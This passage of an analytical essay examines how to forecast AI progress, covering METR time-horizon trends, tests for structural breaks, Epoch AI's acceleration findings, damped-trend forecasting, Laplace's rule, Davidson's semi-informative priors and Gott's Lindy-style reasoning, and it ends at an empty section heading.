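METR's trend line treats every tenfold rise in horizon as the same amount of progress. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, based on which AIs had succeeded at it. They then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people.

Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that could do the 3-minute tasks therefore needed only a small improvement to do the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, required a much larger improvement.

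For example, suppose tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours have difficulties of 10, 11 and 15, and AI ability rises by one point a year. The horizon grows tenfold in the first year and then takes four years to grow tenfold again. Someone looking only at horizons would see a sharp slowdown, although ability had risen at a constant rate. The numbers are invented, but leading AIs did pass through this range of horizons between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

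Nguyen and Fithian's method was better than METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the trend's earlier values more than its latest ones.

It also does little to undermine the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's graph, the scores almost matched METR's results. METR's straight-line method seems to have measured ability quite well, but the minutes on its graph can't always be taken literally. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth.

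The finding matters more for forecasts that go beyond METR's tasks. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks that take people months. If difficulty flattens out again, a small improvement in AI could take the horizon from a week to a year. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall while AI kept improving at its usual rate. A forecast of a one-month or 125-year horizon therefore requires extrapolating both AI ability over time and difficulty over task length. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so there is no data on how difficulty changes beyond that length.

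Researchers could collect some of the missing data, but it would be slow and expensive. The timed human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' study took 2,529 hours in total. Timing four people on each of twenty month-long tasks would take 4 × 20 × 167 = 13,360 hours, more than five times as much. Year-long tasks would take about 160,000 hours, and the results would not be available for at least a year. If horizons were still doubling every four months, they would have grown eightfold by then.

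## Should the newest AI results count for more than the older ones?

Better data on long tasks will take years to collect, so for now forecasters have to decide how much of the existing record to use. Including older results helps to average out noise, but those results may come from a process that has ended. Using only recent results avoids that problem, but there are so few of them that one odd score can change the trend.

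Farmer and Lafond's model shows when it pays to discard old data. Suppose an index of AI ability has a seven-year record. It rises by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock of typically 5 points, and a new training method may have changed the fixed amount two years ago. If nothing changed, all seven years together give the best estimate of the trend. If the rate did change, the five older years bias the estimate. The two effects balance when the change is

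5 × √(1/2 + 1/5) ≈ 4.2 points a year.

If the change is larger than that, forecasts from the last two years alone will be closer on average.

### Testing for a structural break

A structural break test checks whether a series needs two trends instead of one. It compares the errors from a single line fitted to all the data with the errors from separate lines fitted before and after some date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a break counts only if the errors shrink by more than chance would usually produce. If the date isn't known in advance, a statistician has to try many dates and demand stronger evidence, because the best of them will look good by chance.

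In the example, 4.2 points is also the standard error of the estimated change in rate. By convention, an estimate must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, which here means 8.2 points. If the rate really rose by 6 points a year, a forecaster should discard the older data, but the test would detect the break only about 30% of the time, so failing to detect one is poor evidence that none occurred.

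Changes are hardest to detect near the end of a series. The test would find a rise of 10 points a year about 75% of the time if it came halfway through the seven years, but only about 28% of the time if it came six months before the end. Six months of data is also too little to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump, since both put the last few points above the old line.

In March 2025, METR had to choose whether to give newer results more weight. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' study, found that horizons had grown at nearly the same rate in 2023–2025 as in 2019–2025; the two rates differed by at most 11%. METR also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026.

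Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes. Growth at the long-run rate would have raised that to about three hours a year later, and growth at the recent rate would have raised it to between 5 and 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours. The trend through the six recent models gave the better forecast, but METR was reasonable not to rely on it, because a trend through six points will often be wrong.

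### Three doubling times, three dates

Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. The table uses three of METR's doubling times and starts in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Implied horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | April 2028 | 31 hours |
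| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | 55 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | 113 hours |

These dates show how the choice of period affects the result and are not forecasts. Some of the gap also comes from the tasks, because the first row uses METR's original set and the other two use the enlarged one. The two shorter doubling times are probably slightly too short, because METR calculated them before its March 2026 correction. Lowering the newest model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of roughly eight since the start of 2024.

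Errors in the human completion times seem to matter much less for the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more; counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this possible bias remains untested.

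The starting point is another source of error. The range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5 hours gives a date of November 2027, and starting from 66 hours gives July 2026. That sixteen-month gap is about as wide as the one between the first and last rows of the table. Starting from a line fitted through several models would narrow the gap, but the line would again depend on the period chosen.

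None of the table's three dates had passed by the end of November 2026. In April the three trends were still close together, at about 15, 17 and 19 hours, so METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview could not show which one fit best.

METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set. Progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but exponential growth is compatible with all three rows. The article also describes METR's earlier plot as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the middle row. At that rate, AI would reach tasks that take people a working month in May 2027.

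The update included tasks that need judgment, and AI did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So all three doubling times could be poor guides to that kind of work.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is about 90% faster. Of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, it used the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

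When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines scored better than one in 90% of the resamples on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on a stricter one. This is good evidence of an acceleration but weak evidence of when it happened. Epoch also excluded the first and last tenth of the dates, so it could not have found a break at the very end of 2025, and it did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve.

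The date range ends about three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models could still have started the acceleration, because two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. If the new models caused one, the best fit would start the steeper line before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in capabilities when it compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, a mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, tested it on the next six months, and repeated this with later cutoff dates. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models were the best overall choice. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump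 and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend might not be detectable. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, so AI progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

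So far the faster rate has held. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that records set by reasoning models had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The last record in the data, set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was 162.5, close to the 162.0 that the line gives for that date.

Poorly chosen endpoints can make a steady trend look like a break. In Epoch's data, the record rose by 9.5 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by 18 points a year until Claude Fable 5, so the pace seems to have nearly doubled. If we instead start from o1-mini and split the data at GPT-5, released only two months before GPT-5 Pro, the rate is about 15 points a year both before and after the split.

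Infobae reports that METR found Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Nearly all of that earlier period falls after Epoch's break, so if both results are right, AI progress at Anthropic has sped up twice in under two years.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation because including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. They strengthen his case, but they are a few points at the end of one company's record, where a jump and a faster trend are hardest to tell apart.

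### A lasting change or a one-off gain

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster progress since 2024 is temporary because it came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total compute only doubles. Its share reaches 5% after six months and 25% after a year. Another tenfold increase would need 125% of the total, so from then on reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total compute.

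On this account, progress returns to its old rate in 2026 or 2027, but the gains remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been if they had doubled every seven months. The faster rate could instead continue, either because training models to reason keeps improving them or because AI speeds up research.

The two explanations predict similar results at first. If horizons keep doubling every 3.5 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they reach a working month in March 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in spring 2028. If the doubling time returns to seven months at the end of 2026, they reach a working month less than three months later than that, but don't reach a working year until mid-2029.

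A slowdown would also take months to show up in Epoch's index. If progress had dropped back to 6 points a year the day after the release of Claude Fable 5, new records would have stayed inside Epoch's 90% prediction range for six months, until about mid-December 2026.

One piece of evidence for a temporary gain comes from a commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, who observed that METR's 80% horizons rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then seemed to return to their earlier slope after o3. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.6 lay on the same line as o3 and GPT-5.2. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown, and the post's author wanted more data before calling the slowdown in the 80% horizons a trend. That caution is sensible because Moss's and METR's 80% horizons differed so much.

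Results from real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so in seven months they more than doubled the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time. That is faster than the trend before 2024.

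But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both findings can be true, since agents can become much better at hard tasks while still failing too many easier ones to reach 80%. OpenAI's agents also still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the task lengths METR reports may not apply to real work even if its growth rate does.

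*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater research effort. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues for a more lasting cause. It accepts that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up at Anthropic, but says these can't explain why it has continued. This is a good argument against explaining the speed-up as a single jump, but a weaker one against reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up for a year or more before the gains ran out.

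The steady rise of 14 points a year in Epoch's data also counts against a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, because that return would be visible by now. But a lasting change in the rate and a long temporary one would both have produced the same straight line. METR saw no sign of major obstacles to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

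### What forecasting research recommends

Forecasting researchers have tested how far to project recent trends, mostly outside technology. Since 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run the M-competitions, in which forecasting methods predict the hidden final part of many real series. One of the most reliable simple methods has been the damped trend, which assumes that growth will continue but fade. If the latest trend is b per period and the damping factor is φ, a number between 0 and 1, the forecast for h periods ahead is

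current level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h).

In the M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 time series, a method that damped recent trends had an average error of about 12.7%. The same method without damping, which projected the trends at full strength, had an average error of 13.8%, worse than the 13.1% from assuming no trend at all.

Damping METR's fastest trend makes little difference in the short run. Horizons that double every 89 days double 4.1 times a year. With a damping factor of 0.8 a year, they double 3.3 times in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 2.1 in the third. This delays a working-month horizon from January to April 2027, and a working-year horizon from November 2027 to October 2028.

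The factor of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the M4 results may not carry over to AI. The M4 series came mainly from business, finance, economics and population statistics, and the longest forecasts covered six years. Many of those trends fade for ordinary reasons, such as a product running out of new customers. But technology costs have often fallen at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades, and Farmer and Lafond found that years of fast decline tended to follow one another. That is a reason to damp technology trends less, at least when forecasting with percentage changes.

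The *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2015), by Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe, lists reasons for forecasters to be more cautious about a trend, including an unstable series, a conflict with known causes, and a forecast that reaches further ahead than the record goes back. For the last reason, a trend that began in 2024 supports a forecast to 2028 much better than one to 2035. The reason about causes doesn't help much here, because the dispute is about whether the causes will last.

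Another approach is to average forecasts from several periods instead of choosing one. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a break can reduce forecast errors, and later research found that such averaging often works well. The three doubling times in the table equal 1.8, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, which average 2.9. At that rate, AI would reach the working-month horizon around the start of June 2027. Because the periods overlap, the average gives most weight to models released since 2024 and least to those from before 2023. It is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows whether a break is permanent, but it will be too slow if the recent rate lasts and too fast if the old rate returns.

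### Overreacting and underreacting

People weigh recent evidence differently than a statistical model would. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind, which favours recent and vivid ones. Investors often make a similar mistake with trends. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer (2014) found in several surveys that investors expected high returns after share prices had risen, but the returns that followed tended to be lower.

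A record AI score can easily lead people to give the newest result too much weight. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* wrote that people were "going crazy" about the result for Opus 4.6. That result covered only one model and had a very wide range, so it deserved some weight, but much less than the two years of records in Epoch's index.

People also often give new evidence too little weight. In a 1960s experiment, the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of red and blue chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 8 red chips and 4 blue ones, putting each chip back before drawing the next. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at around 70 or 80%. The correct answer is about 97%, because the odds are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or roughly 30 to 1. Someone who dismisses each new AI result because it covers only a few months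 can make the same mistake repeatedly, even when the results together are strong evidence.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Cade Massey and George Wu, 2005) examines when people overreact to signs of change and when they underreact. Participants watched a series of coloured balls and estimated the chance that the process producing them had changed. They overreacted when changes were rare and the evidence was noisy, and underreacted when changes were common and the evidence was clear. They paid too much attention to the latest balls and too little to how often the process changed and how noisy the evidence was.

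AI has features of both situations. A single time horizon is noisy, which makes overreaction likely. But the field has changed its methods several times in fifteen years, so a forecaster who assumes that breaks are rare may be slow to accept a real one. Forecasters can guard against both errors by deciding before the next result what would count as evidence of a change. Even if the trend is steady, about one record in twenty should fall above Epoch's 90% range by chance. If the errors were independent, two in a row would do so about once in 400 times. Leading models share methods and tests, so the true chance is higher, but two in a row would still be much better evidence of a break than one very high score.

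## What should one expect when there is almost no record to go on?

Forecasters need at least a few results to weigh new ones against old ones, and for some of the biggest questions about AI they have almost none. By most definitions nobody has built AGI yet, and only a handful of inventions have changed AI research as much as deep learning did. For such cases, forecasters have a few rules for estimating a probability from little more than a length of time.

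### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial any chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After S successes in n trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

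(S + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise again. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that we now know how the Sun works, so we no longer have reason to treat every probability of a sunrise as equally plausible.

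AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, and no system yet counts as AGI, there have been 70 failures. The chance of failing again next year is 71/72, then 72/73 the year after, and so on. For ten years,

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%,

which leaves about a 12% chance of success.

Assuming complete ignorance at the start is hard to defend. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The second figure also depends on treating each year as one trial. It becomes 99% if each trial is a month and 83% if each is two years.

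*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence by making the trials infinitely short. After T years without success, the chance of a success in the next t years is t/(t + T). For AGI, after 70 years without success, the chance in the next 10 years is 10/80, or 12.5%. The correction hardly matters after that long, because the original rule gives 11% even with decade-long trials. But the corrected rule still includes an imaginary success, so it is too optimistic about projects we should expect to take a long time.

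### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and far less computing than a year does now, so it seems odd to count the two equally. Suppose instead that each year of work by one researcher is a trial, and that the number of researchers grows by 11% a year. The next ten years would then contain about 1.8 times as many trials as all of history so far, and the chance of success in that time would be 1.8/2.8, or about 65%.

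Counting trials by computing power gives an even higher figure. If every operation in the largest training run (the computing used to train a single AI system) counts as a trial, then a run ten times larger than any before it has a 90% chance of producing AGI. By the figures below, the largest run grew tenfold more than 17 times between 1956 and 2020. This method would have given a 90% chance of AGI each time, but none of those runs produced it.

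Counting percentage increases makes more sense, so that going from 100 researcher-years to 200 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This treats the amount of effort needed as uncertain by many powers of ten. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and the answer returns to about 12%.

With computing, the growth has not been steady. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts with the computing that $1 would buy in 1956 and ends with GPT-3 in 2020. The price of computing fell by 11 powers of ten over that period, and spending on the largest run rose from $1 to about $4.6 million, which adds another 6.7. For 2020 to 2036, he assumes two more powers of ten from falling prices. Spending adds 1.3 if the largest run costs $100 million by 2036, or 4.3 if it costs $100 billion. Putting these figures into Sevilla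 and Erdil's formula gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of

3.3/(3.3 + 17.7) ≈ 16% or 6.3/(6.3 + 17.7) ≈ 26%,

compared with 20% if we count calendar years from 2020.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson, who also wrote the report on explosive growth, wanted to keep the simplicity of Laplace's rule without its absurd starting point. He defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His main change is to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower one, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next t years becomes

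t/(N + n + t − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. A larger N has the same effect as adding years of failure before 1956. With N = 300, after 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he also considered a more cautious assumption of a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes N about 300. Another was open mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 a year. A third was technologies that transformed work and society. He assumed there had been two of these, which implied that N should be above 130. He considers all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range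 of 100 to 1,000 for N, with 300 as his central choice.

The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| What counts as a trial | N = 1,000 | N = 300 | N = 100 | N = 100, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

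(N always refers to calendar years. Davidson converts it for the other two rows.)

The second row is higher than the first because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research was growing by about 11%, so he counted each calendar year as about 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 years of failure then become 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become 40, which gives 40/498, or 8%. Counting from 2000 raises the estimates because it discards most of the years of failure. The argument for starting then is that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around that time.

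Davidson's overall central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. For the central estimate, he gave 30% of the weight to each row and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. For the low estimate, he gave no weight to computing power, and for the high one, he mostly counted from 2000. Davidson says he set these weights by intuition.

Sixty-four years of failure should lower our estimate of the chance of success surprisingly little. If N is 300, the chance of success in the next year falls only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take centuries or more, because the failures so far don't justify so low an estimate on their own.

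Davidson doesn't need a literal first trial, because he can start with a judgment such as "a 25% chance within a century" and work back to N. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* fairly objects that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial", but that doesn't make the method useless, as the commenter claims.

A more serious problem is that the method uses no evidence about how close AI is to its goal. Between the end of 2020 and 2026, language models went from writing passable paragraphs to winning mathematics medals. The calendar-year version treats those six years as six more failures, which lower the chance of AGI in the following 16 years from 4.22% to 4.16%. Davidson lists this omission as a weakness and presents his 8% as a starting point for people to update, which those who still quote it today have not done.

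### Gott's argument and Lindy's law

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he assumed a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of the Wall's life. That implied a 50% chance that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down after 20. Gott (1993) described the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* and used it to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the human species will have a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years.

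The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a process has lasted T years and will last F more. If we are observing it at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has passed, T/(T + F), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The process ends within the next f years if F is less than f, which means that this share is greater than T/(T + f). The probability of that is

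1 − T/(T + f) = f/(f + T).

This is identical to Sevilla and Erdil's corrected version of Laplace's rule, so a forecaster who gets the same answer from both has no extra evidence for it.

Setting f equal to T gives a probability of one half. This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander illustrates it with two geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. Even a visitor who knows nothing about geysers should expect the second to erupt first. The formula gives the second a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the hour, compared with about one in 900 million for the first.

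Alexander then applies the rule to the scaling up of AI systems. Most people date the current era of scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. Someone who knew nothing else should give it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more. He thinks anyone who says the trend will stop sooner should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they aren't using Lindy's law.

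He says the trend will continue for seven more years "on average", but seven is the median, and the mean is infinite. The formula gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts more than 63 further years and a 1% chance that it lasts more than 693, and these probabilities fall too slowly for the mean to be finite. If we count anything beyond 100 more years as exactly 100, the mean is 19 years, and raising that cap to 10,000 years raises the mean to 51.

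Some versions of Lindy's law use the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signals from alien technology, defines the law as an expected remaining life proportional to age. If the mean remaining life always equals the age T, the chance of surviving another f years is (T/(T + f))². For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life is only 2.9 years. Two rules that sound the same can therefore give probabilities that differ by nearly a factor of two.

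The starting date matters even more. If the trend began in 2010, when Alexander dates the start of modern deep learning, it is 16 years old and has an 11% chance of ending within two years. But he also writes that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape. If Epoch AI is right that progress sped up in April 2024, the current trend was only two years old when he wrote and had a 50% chance of changing again within two years. That change could be another acceleration, because the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change.

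### When will the next paradigm arrive?

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, applies the same rule to the view that AGI is far away because language models will have to be replaced. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance was nine more years. The chance of one within f years is f/(f + 9), which reaches 25% at three years. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equal advance within about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who insist on a new paradigm should think it could arrive by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

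The result depends on which events count. Alexander lists the landmarks that led to today's language models, beginning with the first neural networks in the 1950s. The table applies his rule to each later landmark.

| Most recent event that counts | Years before 2026 | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% |
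| Transformers and language models, 2017 | 9 | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 43% |
| Models that reason before answering, 2024 | 2 | 60% |

It is reasonable for a higher standard to give a lower probability. But nobody has measured the size of these advances, so a forecaster can get almost any figure in the last column by choosing what counts as "equally large".

Using several events instead of only the latest should make the estimate more stable. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for this is

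1 − (T/(T + t))^S,

where S is the number of events and T is the time since the first of them. The four landmarks since 2010 give 1 − (16/19)⁴, or a 50% chance of another within three years. If only deep learning and the transformer count, the figure is 29%. If we use all six landmarks and start in 1955, it is 22%. The extra data narrow the range, but the choice of list still changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

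Alexander's list also shows how the rule would have done in the past. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given the same 25% chance of another landmark within three years, but the next one on the list came 34 years later. In 2009, after a 42-year wait, it would have given only a 7% chance within three years, and deep learning arrived the next year. Neither result refutes the rule, which gives only probabilities, but its estimate was lowest just before the breakthrough. The long gap may also owe more to which landmarks are on the list than to the history itself. Adding backpropagation, the method for training multi-layer networks that became popular in 1986, would split the 43 years between the second and third landmarks roughly in half.

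Alexander thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait for the next paradigm in AI. Even if each paradigm is harder to find than the last, he argues, fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances about constant, and AI has gained researchers unusually fast. The history of computer chips fits this argument better than that of the wider US economy, where productivity growth slowed even though the number of researchers grew.

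Alexander also expects a new paradigm to have large effects soon after its invention. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. His expectation is plausible for a method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data. If a method had to learn from robots acting in the real world, companies might first have to spend years building new equipment.

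Even if the 25% estimate is right, it is the chance of any advance as large as the transformer, which might not be the one AGI needs. If half of such advances would supply what language models lack, the chance of getting a suitable one within three years is about 13%.

### Is the moment random?

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves argued that Gott's derivation is wrong. Before learning how old something is, we can assume we arrived at a random moment in its life. Once we know its age, we should use our earlier beliefs about how long such things last and rule out only lifespans shorter than that age. Gott's formula follows from this only if we can't identify any natural time scale for the process.

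Caves gives examples in which we know more than the formula takes into account, which is only how long something has lasted so far. On a woman's 50th birthday, the formula gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. For a 30-minute timer that has been running for 20 minutes, it gives a two in three chance of at least ten more minutes, although we know the timer will stop after exactly ten. An excited atom's age, by contrast, has no effect on how much longer it will last.

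These examples show that Lindy's law assumes survival is evidence of durability, as it is for a book that people still read after 300 years. People wear out, so the older a person is, the fewer years they can expect to have left. An AI trend could be like either. Its age is a reason to expect it to continue if it has lasted because researchers keep finding ways around obstacles. But if it has lasted because companies keep spending a larger share of a limited amount of money, each year brings it closer to its end.

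In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports testing his formula on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. With one case undecided, 94.55% had stayed in office for a time inside his 95% range. This proves less than it seems to, because Caves's mathematics shows that the formula should be right on average for a large group observed at an arbitrary date, whatever the typical lifespan. It can still be badly wrong about a particular member. For example, it gives a US president who has served seven years a 50% chance of serving seven more, which the Constitution forbids. The 95% range is also very wide, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it.

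People are asking how long AI progress will last because it has been dramatic, not because they picked AI from a list of trends on an arbitrary date. Suppose many trends last ten years each, and the public notices them only after seven. Everyone who asks about a seven-year-old trend will see it end within three years, but Lindy's law gives it a 70% chance of lasting longer than that.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a related argument. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially until it does, half of them will be asking during the last doubling. If interest doubles every five years, a randomly chosen one of them should think there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years, whereas Gott's formula gives 5/75, or 7%. The commenter is right that treating all moments equally is a flaw, but the replacement is no better,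 because interest in AI also grew quickly in the early 1980s and anyone who reasoned this way then would have been wrong.

### When a default is good enough

The rules also leave out known limits. Suppose companies spend 1% of world output on computing for AI and double that share every year. After five years they would be spending 32%, more than the world now invests in everything. After seven they would need 128%. If progress depended on that doubling, it could not last seven more years, which is Lindy's median. Shortages of electricity or training data could end the trend sooner, though more efficient methods could also keep it going after spending slowed.

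Plane speeds show how much such knowledge can matter. By 1976 speed records had been rising for at least 63 years, so Gott's formula gave only a 14% chance that the rise would end within ten years, but it ended that year. Alexander himself cites plane speeds as a case where a good engineer and a good economist could have seen the limit coming.

He defends Lindy's law as a default for people who lack this kind of understanding, and doesn't claim that it is better than having it. People who claim to understand AI, he says, should show their calculations. He notes that forecasters who study data centres in detail think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years.

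A forecaster can replace the default gradually, using Caves's method of removing what the evidence rules out. Suppose limits on power and money are certain to end a seven-year-old trend within ten more years. Gott's formula gave that a probability of 10/17, so we divide by 10/17 to make it certain. The chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to

(2/9)/(10/17) ≈ 38%,

and the median falls from seven years to just under three. Knowledge can also lengthen a forecast. If data centres already under construction guaranteed two more years of progress, the rule would apply from age nine, and the median end would be eleven years away.

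The defence fails when two defaults contradict each other. Suppose that five more years of the current trend would be enough to produce AGI. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 7/12, or 58%, chance of lasting that long, so AGI should have at least a 58% chance of arriving within five years. But the world has also gone 70 years without AGI, and applying the same rule to that record gives AGI only a 7% chance of arriving in that time. Someone who knew nothing else about AI would have no reason to prefer one record to the other. Alexander chooses the trend, probably because he thinks rising test scores are better evidence about AI's future than the fact that nobody has built AGI. That is sensible, but it relies on a view about how AI progress works, so he is no longer treating AI as a black box.

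The default is therefore weakest for the next few years of the AI trend, because companies' budgets and construction plans are much better evidence than the trend's age. It is more defensible for the date of the next paradigm, because nobody has a tested theory of when such inventions arrive. Even then, the forecaster should decide which past advances count before doing the arithmetic.

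## Whose forecasts have come closer so far?

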